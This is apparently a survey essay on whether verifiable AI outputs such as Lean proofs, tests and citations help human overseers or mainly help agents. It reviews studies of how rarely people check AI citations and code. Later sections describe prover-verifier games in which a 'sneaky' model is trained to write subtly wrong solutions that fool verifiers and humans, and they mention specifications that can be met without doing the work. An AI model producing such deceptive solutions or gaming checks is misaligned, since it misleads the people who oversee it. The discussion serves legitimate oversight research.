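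A measurable result isn't enough either, at least so far. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Success was a measurable gain in performance, and the task was solvable, since people had solved it. The best agents reached 15% of the human gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A defender of the law could reply that each check required an expensive experiment, so the task lacked Wei's second property, speed. That's fair, but it means that far fewer tasks are "easy to verify" than are measurable.

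The gap also can't show that agents gain more from checks than people do, because where no good check exists, people lack it too. The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions and still needed days to review the papers, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two.

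## Two views that reject the choice between people and agents

Miranda, Lahiri, Sutton and Wei all think a passed check is useful, but they disagree about whether people or agents should use it. Two other views reject that choice. According to the first, a mechanical check can't replace human understanding, so it matters little whether a person or an agent runs it. According to the second, a proof or test is a neutral tool whose effect depends on who writes the specification and who decides whether to accept the result.

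### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the movement to make software reliable by proving programs correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* they argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it, not because it has a valid derivation. A proof about a program is long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody puts it through any of that, and it can't earn the same trust. Many people took the later success of proof assistants as a refutation. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, think half of the argument survives: mechanical checking works, but people still don't read what passes.

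Two of the three returned to the subject in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that writing a proof now takes almost no effort while reading one takes as much as ever, so a company that publishes hundreds at once is asking mathematicians to drop their own research and sort through them. They don't accept that a Lean check solves this problem, for three reasons they label specification, regress and utility.

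The specification objection starts from Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A smaller cube-shaped hollow sealed inside it adds another 8, 12 and 6, for a total of 4. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler assumed that solids have no holes or hollows because in 1750 nobody had the concepts to rule them out, and mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples to get the definition right. DeMillo and Lipton say that writing the definition in Lean doesn't remove this work. If a model gets one boundary condition wrong when it translates a conjecture, it will produce a valid proof of a different statement.

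Miranda and Buzzard would agree with most of that, since both tell people to read the statement. But DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. The Riemann hypothesis is about as interesting as any theorem, yet Lean's kernel accepted a proof of it that same month, against a definition already in the library.

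They ask under "regress" who checks the checker. Anyone who trusts a Lean proof also trusts the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They also list the language model's own reasoning, which is a mistake because the kernel checks every step the model proposes. Their more serious worry is that a single false lemma in a shared library could undermine every later proof that uses it, and that nobody may be reading closely enough to notice. In formal logic, one false statement is enough to prove anything.

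The utility objection is that even if the statement is right and the kernel has no bugs, knowing that a proof exists is of little use if no one can read it. A machine-verified proof, they write, transmits one bit, verified or not verified, whereas mathematicians want techniques they can use on other problems. A better checker would not answer this objection. But they overstate it when they put the value of an unreadable paper at effectively zero. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds the OpenAI papers "atrociously written" and sometimes wrong, but also sees "some tremendous ideas" in them, which someone could presumably extract.

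DeMillo and Lipton don't want to ban Lean proofs. They propose a test that would show an audience whether a person understands a result, though a result could fail it and still be true. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings, so a company could pick one theorem and send someone to explain it, defend its definitions and answer the audience's questions. Alpöge could have defended the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis at such a meeting, but neither he nor anyone else could have explained the whole proof.

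### Understanding as the goal

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A company that treats the problems as a benchmark can get the solution and skip the rest, much as a program can meet the order-only sorting specification without sorting its input.

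Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would change the proxy by giving a "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have earned until now. Doğan, a postdoc in Munich and a contributor to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), is more critical of the signatories. Universities have counted papers for decades, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing them.

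Mathematicians also disagree about the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, accepts that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes, then differences between those, and so on. For cubes, the third row of differences is always 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but the attempt helped him understand polynomials when he met them later. He didn't sign because he thinks mathematicians fall on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, want to understand in order to solve problems. Hales values a third goal, the reliability of mathematics in support of science and civilisation, and proof assistants provide that reliability.

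In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows an account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until compelled to accept it. Lean automates the skeptic's part. But a person who plays that part gets more out of it than someone who only hears that Lean accepted the claim. If you try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, you fail, and the failure convinces you that two is the maximum.

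Friedman is right about most readers, who haven't run the check and trust people who have. But this authority is unusual because an outsider with a large enough computer can repeat the check, as dozens did for the Riemann proof. Mathematicians also rely on authority already. Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and the other contributor to *Two responses*, points out that they routinely use theorems they haven't digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb.

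### Certainty without understanding

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated valid proof without grasping some of the ideas that made it work. AI can now produce the logical kind alone. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution in mathematics needs both, so they side with the medallists. They also describe the opposite failure, where a brilliant and intelligible argument has gaps and other people can't build on it because they don't know whether the theorem is true.

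Their distinction between certifying that something is correct and explaining why is still the best reply to DeMillo and Lipton, because a tool can do the first well without helping with the second. The blogger sunshowers (2026) says in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that separating the two is the purpose of a system like Lean. The post is a reply to a science communicator who had mocked the Riemann proof as something nobody could check.

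People overseeing an AI's work often need only the certificate. Someone who sends private messages over Signal wants code without security holes and has no reason to care how the proof works. But a researcher deciding whether the same method will work on another protocol needs to understand the reasoning in the proof.

Cohn (2026) gives a good answer to this reply in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. Cohn denies that anyone can sharply separate mathematics from its uses, with outsiders asking questions and mathematicians supplying only the answers. People who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to ask. In the Signal case, for example, whoever wrote the specification had to know what an attacker might try.

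Kallel and El Louadi describe a related problem. A person who read a proof line by line also checked the statement, because nobody can follow an argument without understanding the objects it is about. When a machine checks the proof instead, someone has to examine the statement as a separate task. They trace the difficulty to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that formal verification can relate only formal objects to one another. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, you would first need a formal version of the question, and then you would have to ask whether that version was right, so at some point a person has to judge. A certificate without understanding therefore seems enough when people already agree on the statement, but much less so when the statement is new.

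### The view that the output is neutral

If the outcome depends entirely on the statement being proved and on who judges that statement, the proof itself may favour neither people nor agents. This view combines points from several sources, none of which argues for all of it. The Fields medallists write in their declaration that the effect on mathematics will depend largely on the people who control the technology. Kallel and El Louadi want a checker independent of the model and a named person with time set aside to certify that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Miranda suspects that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human, in which case people can't hand over the job of specifying it.

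Kallel and El Louadi support their part by comparing two releases of OpenAI results. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 (the geometry result that Miranda didn't feel able to judge), five mathematicians published a digested version the same day, and it entered the literature within weeks. In August the company released ten more results, this time with Lean proofs that had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1, so people had little to read. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for the release, and according to its metadata, agents had reviewed it.

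One of the ten, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about algebras built from groups, had a 223-line statement. A critic attacked it within a day, an OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critic, and the dispute was still open four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the statement and explained what it meant. The Riemann proof, by contrast, had an already vetted statement and plenty of volunteers.

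This fits the neutrality view, but the cases differ in other ways. Very few people both know the relevant algebra and read Lean, while thousands cared about the Riemann hypothesis. Kallel and El Louadi also concede that reading the Connes statement alone wouldn't have been enough, because the argument was about how the proof handled one of its conditions.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a specification should come from outside the model. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and had AI models review the code with no specification. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops too early. Bugs that broke rules from specialist fields were harder to catch. Four models each reviewed five such functions five times, and all 20 reviews of one function missed that it broke a medical coding rule about which codes can't be the main diagnosis.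 Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this every time and described the swapped figures as the official ones.

Tests written in advance caught every bug, as expected, since whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. A mistake in one experiment was more useful. The functions' built-in descriptions stated the correct rules, which gave the reviewing model a specification it wasn't meant to have, so Zietsman had to rewrite the descriptions and start again. When a second model never learned a rule, a sentence from someone who knows it can fill the gap.

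People and models divide the work differently from one project to another. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, develops the specifications as well as the programs and proofs, and people review the results. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), agents found the proofs and wrote them in Lean, while the author chose the questions and checked the main formal definitions and statements.

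*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a system that is awkward for the neutrality view. The system, AI-GREEMENT, designs protocols that computers in a network use to agree on the order of commands. Experts fix the safety properties in advance. An agent is meant to write each candidate protocol in Lean, try to prove those properties, and revise the protocol when the attempt exposes a flaw. The system has already found that one published protocol lets two machines execute conflicting commands in opposite orders. People set the specification, as the view recommends, but the agent can still improve its designs without supervision. Control over the specification therefore determines what the agent works towards, but not whether people or agents benefit more from the check.

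### What a training run and a person each need

People checking an AI's work and agents checking their own have different needs, so work on checks probably doesn't help both about equally, as it would if checks were neutral in every respect.

| Feature of a check | For a training run | For a person deciding whether to accept the work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Essential, because training needs so many verdicts | Hours are tolerable for one important result |
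| Volume | Many tasks of suitable difficulty | One task, the one in question |
| Graded score | Lets a model learn from partial success | Of little use for a proof, since a nearly finished one proves nothing |
| Short statement | Makes no difference to the verdict | Essential, because someone has to read it |
| Readable reason | Unnecessary | Optional for certainty, necessary for understanding |
| Independence from the model | The model must not be able to alter the checker | The same, and preferably someone other than the developer runs it |

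People and agents most clearly share a need for independent checks, because a hole that lets a model pass without doing the work will spoil a training run and mislead a person. Good libraries also help both. Mathlib kept the statement of the Riemann hypothesis short, and AI-GREEMENT's agent built better models and finished proofs faster as its library of reusable lemmas grew. People and agents only partly share a need for speed, which matters to a person mainly when a proof is very large.

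Other features could be developed for people or agents separately. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* wants better ways to compress the history of a proof attempt, including which tactics an agent has tried and how they failed. This would help an agent a good deal but wouldn't help a person who only wants to know whether to accept the finished proof.

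Reusing library definitions has roughly the opposite effect. If a private definition and the library's definition mean the same thing, the verdict and the reward are the same, so a developer who cares only about the reward has little reason to use the library's. But the Connes statement had 22 definitions of its own, and a specialist would have had to compare each one with its standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using the library wherever it has the concept.

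Readability is harder to classify as a benefit to people or to agents. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests searching for shorter equivalents of a machine's proof, for instance by replacing repeated passages with a single definition. This seems useful to human readers, but it might also help agents. Letovsky cites work suggesting that definitions which compress existing mathematics can make new results easier to find. Shortened proofs can still be long, and even the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to tens of thousands of lines.

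So a single verdict may be neutral, but a decision about which feature to improve often isn't.

### What new work adds

Unit tests and proof assistants existed long before language models. We should therefore judge whether new work on checkable outputs favours people or agents only by what it adds to what would have happened anyway.

For tests the starting point is high, since programmers were already writing and running them routinely. For proofs it is low. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), software verification remained largely theoretical for decades, and even small proofs took a lot of human effort. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, puts numbers on the change. In 2005 two experts estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week.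 The post assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, and applies this to OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow:

$$166 \times 20 \times 40 = 132{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

OpenAI did it in 17. The factor of 20 is a guess, and computer time costs money. One commenter estimates the computing bill at one or two million dollars, roughly the cost of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, which would make the saving about tenfold in money. Even a tenfold saving is a large change, so for proofs, unlike tests, most of the effect on helping people check the work or letting agents check themselves is new.

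Some of the benefit goes to people. Another commenter notes that a statement is easier to revise when proofs take little work. Someone who has drafted a specification for sorting could ask a model to prove that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the proof succeeds, the draft is wrong. Hardly anyone would have spent 40 hours a page on proofs to test a draft.

The starting point also depends on who else is doing the work. AI companies already have strong reasons to make checks faster and rewards more informative, so an outside researcher who does the same probably adds little. But Kallel and El Louadi write that the job of reading formal statements "currently belongs to nobody". Agents could therefore be benefiting more from checkable outputs overall, while the next year of outside work would help people more if it went into statements and independent checks. Nobody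 seems to have measured this, and tools built for one group can also serve the other. For example, con-leche helped people certify the Riemann proof, but it would be just as useful in a training run.

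## Whether people use the checks they are given

A citation or test helps a person only if they look at it or rely on someone who has. Researchers can fairly easily measure whether people look at citations, because a web page can record when readers hover over or click a link. For code, researchers mostly have to ask developers what they do.

### How often readers check citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got relevant links, while others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. The researchers counted hovering over a citation, which showed its web address, as a check.

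The 197 people who saw citations checked them in 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Of those people, 42% checked at least once, averaging a little over two checks each. Hovering over a link counted as a check, so the share of answers for which anyone read the source was presumably even lower. The web address may show that a link has nothing to do with the question, but it can't show whether a relevant page supports the claim, which is where Onweller and colleagues found that AI citations most often fail.

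People trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, though relevant links raised trust further. Five links did not raise trust more than one. The advantage of random links disappeared once people had checked them, with those answers averaging 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there were few such answers, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Trust was also generally lower when people checked citations. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check the answers they already doubt, but people might also lose trust because of what they find. Participants chose when to check, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

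Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults who read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. A group of 785 who saw the answers with clickable references trusted them 0.091 points more, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the same answers without references. The researchers also replaced one reference in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust in those answers was 0.021 points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

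Bad links raised trust about as much as good ones, though neither raised it much. Random links earned less trust in the other experiment, but every link there was random, while here a reader could open a good link and never see the bad one. The study can't show how many people opened a source, because it counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating questions. People with references spent an average of about six seconds longer on each answer, which is enough to glance at a link but hardly enough to read a page.

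Both experiments took place in March and early April 2024, when fewer people had used chatbots that cite sources. More recent evidence is limited but consistent with their results. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on all nine. ChatGPT had the most activity, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but they were told to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, so one might have expected more checking than in everyday use.

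Leaving a link unopened can be sensible when little depends on the answer. But checking is also hard work for people who take it seriously. In a survey of researchers who review papers, *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that 96 of 203 said verifying citations took substantial mental effort. They mostly wanted help finding and evaluating the evidence, rather than a tool to do the whole job.

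### Whether citations help people catch errors

Trust is a poor measure of whether a check works, since a good check should raise trust in correct answers and lower it in wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better measure, which is how often people gave an AI's answer as their own. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows the results.

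| Theta's response | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The last column is the measure *J* from *Rate or Fate?*, applied to people instead of a mechanical checker. It starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Adding sources to a bare answer improved people's judgement by about 16 points. Adding an explanation helped less, and only by making people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

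This is good evidence that citations can help people catch errors, because the researchers controlled who saw sources. But the help was limited. With sources and no explanation, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and they were more confident in their final answers than people who saw no sources. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a source, while 45 clicked in every task that offered sources. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more.

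Readers could spot some errors without opening a source. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Across the three questions where the explanation contradicted the answer like this, people still accepted the answer 70% of the time. The sources were also unusually good. All were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could usually find the truth. Opening a source would help less if the page never mentioned the claim.

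Bringing the evidence closer to the claim seems to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people often ignored links to outside pages but engaged more with evidence they could open in place. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge facts that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. In one case, the AI placed a Scottish study in Alberta. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs judged about as well as people who had the full article, and they were faster. People who saw an AI-written explanation were also fast but missed more of the errors.

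This supports GopherCite's use of word-for-word quotations. It also suggests that a model's own account of why it is right makes a poor substitute for the source. The comparison was a little unfair to explanations because the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its responses sometimes included objections. The full article may still be safer for complicated facts.

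Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, extended the idea to statistics. A chatbot might report that 31.3% of a shop's visitors abandoned their carts. Hovering over the number showed how the system had calculated it, from which visitors it counted to the final subtraction. Two experiments with 90 people each compared claims with these citations to the same claims with no explanation. In the first, where every claim was correct, the citations made the claims seem more accurate. In the second, they made wrong claims seem less accurate.

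### Review of AI-written code and tests

Programmers have stronger reasons to check, because they often have to maintain the code afterwards. They also have much more to read. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners. One estimated that reviewing a program by hand takes "three to four times as long" as generating it with AI. If the model takes 10 minutes, review takes 30 to 40, or 75% to 80% of the combined time. A model that wrote twice as fast would save only five minutes. The estimate comes from one person at a small company, and it compares review with generation when both are part of work with AI, so it doesn't show that review takes longer than it did before AI.

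Four of the five said automated checks, including tests, were increasingly important for this reason. One said any rule that matters should be enforced by a linter, software that flags violations automatically. But they didn't think such checks could replace people, partly because code can pass them without anyone understanding it, a result one described as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

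*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, so its figures are self-reported. About 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, while 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code. At least a fifth therefore said both. When reviewing, 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were also not clearly more careful when agents asked permission to do things like run a command or read a file. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of request without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code approved some of the riskiest requests less freely.

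In the survey, more developers gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing (53%) than in any of the other 10 kinds of development work. So developers often supervise an agent least while it writes the tests that they may later rely on. This finding doesn't show whether they read those tests before accepting them, and there seems to be no study that measures this directly.

A developer who sees only that all the tests passed can't tell whether the new tests run the new code or check it properly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) looked at proposed changes that modified both code and tests. Tests written by agents increased the share of changed lines that the test suite runs in only 35.9% of the Java changes and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the other tests may still have been valuable, since a new test can check a line more strictly without running any new ones. But *Beyond Test Presence*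 (2026) found that 11.58% of the expected results stated in AI-written tests were ambiguous or could not be classified, against 1.46% in human-written tests.

People can do much better when a tool shows them the right part of a test, as TiCoder did for developers. The tool in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses plain English instead. It translates a program into structured sentences, highlights those that may not match the request, and asks the user about them. The share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark.

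In most of that evidence, however, a language model with access to the correct program played the user. The researchers also ran a small controlled study with eight people, half of them professional programmers, and eight tasks that the AI's first program had failed. Each person used each of four methods, including TiCoder, on two tasks. The new tool produced more correct programs than the faster methods, and participants rated it highest for finding problems. But nobody reviewed the code unaided, so the study can't show how much any of the tools helped. It also can't show how often people would reject good code, because every program started out wrong. The number of questions is another obstacle. With GPT-5.4, the tool asked about 9 on a typical general task but 86 on a finance task.

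### When one check serves many readers

So far each person has been alone with an answer or a program. When many people read the same result, one of them can check it for all the others. If each of *n* readers checks with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them does is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose the probability *p* that a reader checks a result is 0.1, roughly the hover rate that Ding and colleagues recorded. A public result with 50 readers then gets at least one check with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. For a private answer with one reader, the probability is 0.1. If 50 people each get a private answer from a chatbot, about five will check theirs, and the other 45 will rely on answers nobody has checked.

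The weak point is the assumption that readers decide independently whether to check. Whatever discourages one reader, such as an obscure subject, a check that needs an expensive computer, or a respected name on the result, may discourage them all. Readers may also each assume that someone else has checked. Suppose each reader checks with probability 0.19 for the more interesting half of results and 0.01 for the other half. The average is still 0.1, but with 50 readers the chance of at least one check falls from 0.995 to about 0.70. For the less interesting half it is only 0.39. The Riemann proof, which dozens of volunteers checked, and many of OpenAI's 722 papers seem to differ in roughly this way.

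Even if only a minority of people check answers, a random group of 50 readers will almost certainly include some who do. But real audiences aren't random, and 50 fans of a product who read the same flattering answer about it may include no sceptics.

A check can also miss the problem. If each check finds the error 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 50 readers finds it drops to 0.87. If only a quarter of those who find it tell anybody else, the chance that the others hear about it drops to 0.39. Formal proofs largely avoid the first of these losses because running the kernel gives the same result whoever does it, but this also means that 50 people running one kernel would all miss the same bug. Extra readers do help with judging whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

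### An experiment on errors caught

An experiment could settle whether checkable outputs help people catch errors or only make them more trusting. For code, researchers would give developers changes written by an agent, some with planted bugs. One group would see only the code, and another would also see the agent's tests, all of them passing. In half of the buggy changes, a developer who read the tests carefully could spot the bug. For example, a sorting program that drops repeated numbers might come with a test that expects 3, 1, 3 to become 1, 3. In the other half, the tests would not cover the bug. Researchers would record how often each group accepted good and bad changes, and collect trust ratings as a secondary measure.

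A third group would get the same tests, but a tool would ask them about one or two of the expected results, as TiCoder does. If only this group caught more bugs than the group with no tests, the tests were useful but the developers who weren't asked about them weren't reading them. If the group with ordinary tests caught fewer bugs than the group with no tests, the passing tests were giving developers false reassurance.

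The same design would work for the other outputs. For citations, some of the linked pages should be on topic but not address the claim, which is harder to notice than a broken link or a contradiction. For proofs, people would see a formal statement, sometimes a subtly wrong one, such as the sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order. Half of the people would also learn that the kernel had accepted a proof of the statement, to test whether knowing this makes them read it less carefully.

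Errors in a study should be about as rare as they are in real work, because people who expect half the answers to be wrong may check more than usual. Being watched also affects how often people check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people clicked sources 64% of the time when thinking aloud for a researcher, but 26% in the online experiment. The best setting would therefore be developers' ordinary tools, with a safeguard that removes planted bugs before release.

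Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 30% in the share of errors caught, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to judge about 290 faulty outputs, or more if each person judged several. The eight people in the study by Yuan and colleagues made 16 attempts with each method.

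## Whether training for a machine checker makes outputs easier for people to read

People might check more of what AI models write if it were easier to follow. Developers could pay people to rate how clear each output is and train on the ratings, but that takes a lot of human time. Using a machine checker in place of human readers would be much cheaper. Whether this works seems to depend on how closely the checker's limits resemble a person's.

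### A game between a strong model and a weak one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, using a checker that rewarded only a correct final answer. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. Unlike a reader, the checker ignored the working, so training did not reward clarity.

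People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). They did worst on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

The researchers then tried a prover-verifier game. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. Each round has two steps:

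1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The examples come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles, with a different prompt for each. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

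Both models start afresh in the next round, but the verifier now trains on the wrong solutions that fooled the previous verifier. A trick that worked once tends to fail the next time, so the sneaky prover has to find another. Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right, and the verifier would accept all its solutions and reject every wrong solution.

The prover's reward combines the verifier's score with the known answer. Suppose a prover writes four solutions to one problem, and *V′* is each solution's score minus the average of the four. The rewards would be:

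| Solution | *V′* | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

Oddly, the reward penalises the helpful prover more for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that is fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky one by its style without learning to spot mistakes.

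### How the human judges did

In the main human trial, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were wrong. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The judges became faster and more accurate from round to round when checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they did about as well as they had with solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths and got far fewer answers right. The game therefore kept solutions about as readable as they had been at the start while the prover improved, but didn't make them more readable.

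This reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover's accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final figures as 60% of problems solved with the game and 80% without it. Some of the loss may come from the set-up and have little to do with legibility. The same model acts as both provers, with a different prompt for each, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, perhaps because the model was also learning to give wrong answers.

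The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the seller's relatives. A later solution calculates how much paint two flatmates need to cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. Every other step is right, so a hurried reader could easily miss the error.

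Human judges' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but the evidence is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue or practice may therefore have affected their accuracy, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. If the result is real, it is a serious drawback, because training a model to write clearly for people would also train it to deceive them when prompted differently.

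The size of the verifier also affected the solutions. With a verifier a tenth of the usual size, the prover produced repetitive filler about defining "useful notations" and often got the answer wrong. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out poor tuning as the cause of either result. But both results would make sense if the verifier has to be strong enough to follow a clear solution but too weak to work out an unclear one.

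### Solving first and explaining afterwards

This is an early result from 2024 on one set of easy problems. Training with the game also requires known answers, which are hard to get for the work people most need help checking. Several follow-ups appeared in 2026, but they used models instead of human judges or did not measure readability.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether small models can use the reasoning of larger ones. They gave a small model the first part of a correct piece of reasoning and recorded whether it could reach the answer. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, most of which had been trained on verifiable rewards. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped the small model. Across all the models, more accurate models tended to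 produce less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models, and its reasoning helped the most. That reasoning was long and repetitive, which may suit a small model better than a human reader.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's job in two. They first train one model, the solver, only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's finished solution so that a small verifier can check it. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar. In Kim and Lee's game, a "faithful" translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

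The experiment again used grade-school maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier. The table shows how many test problems each version got right.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

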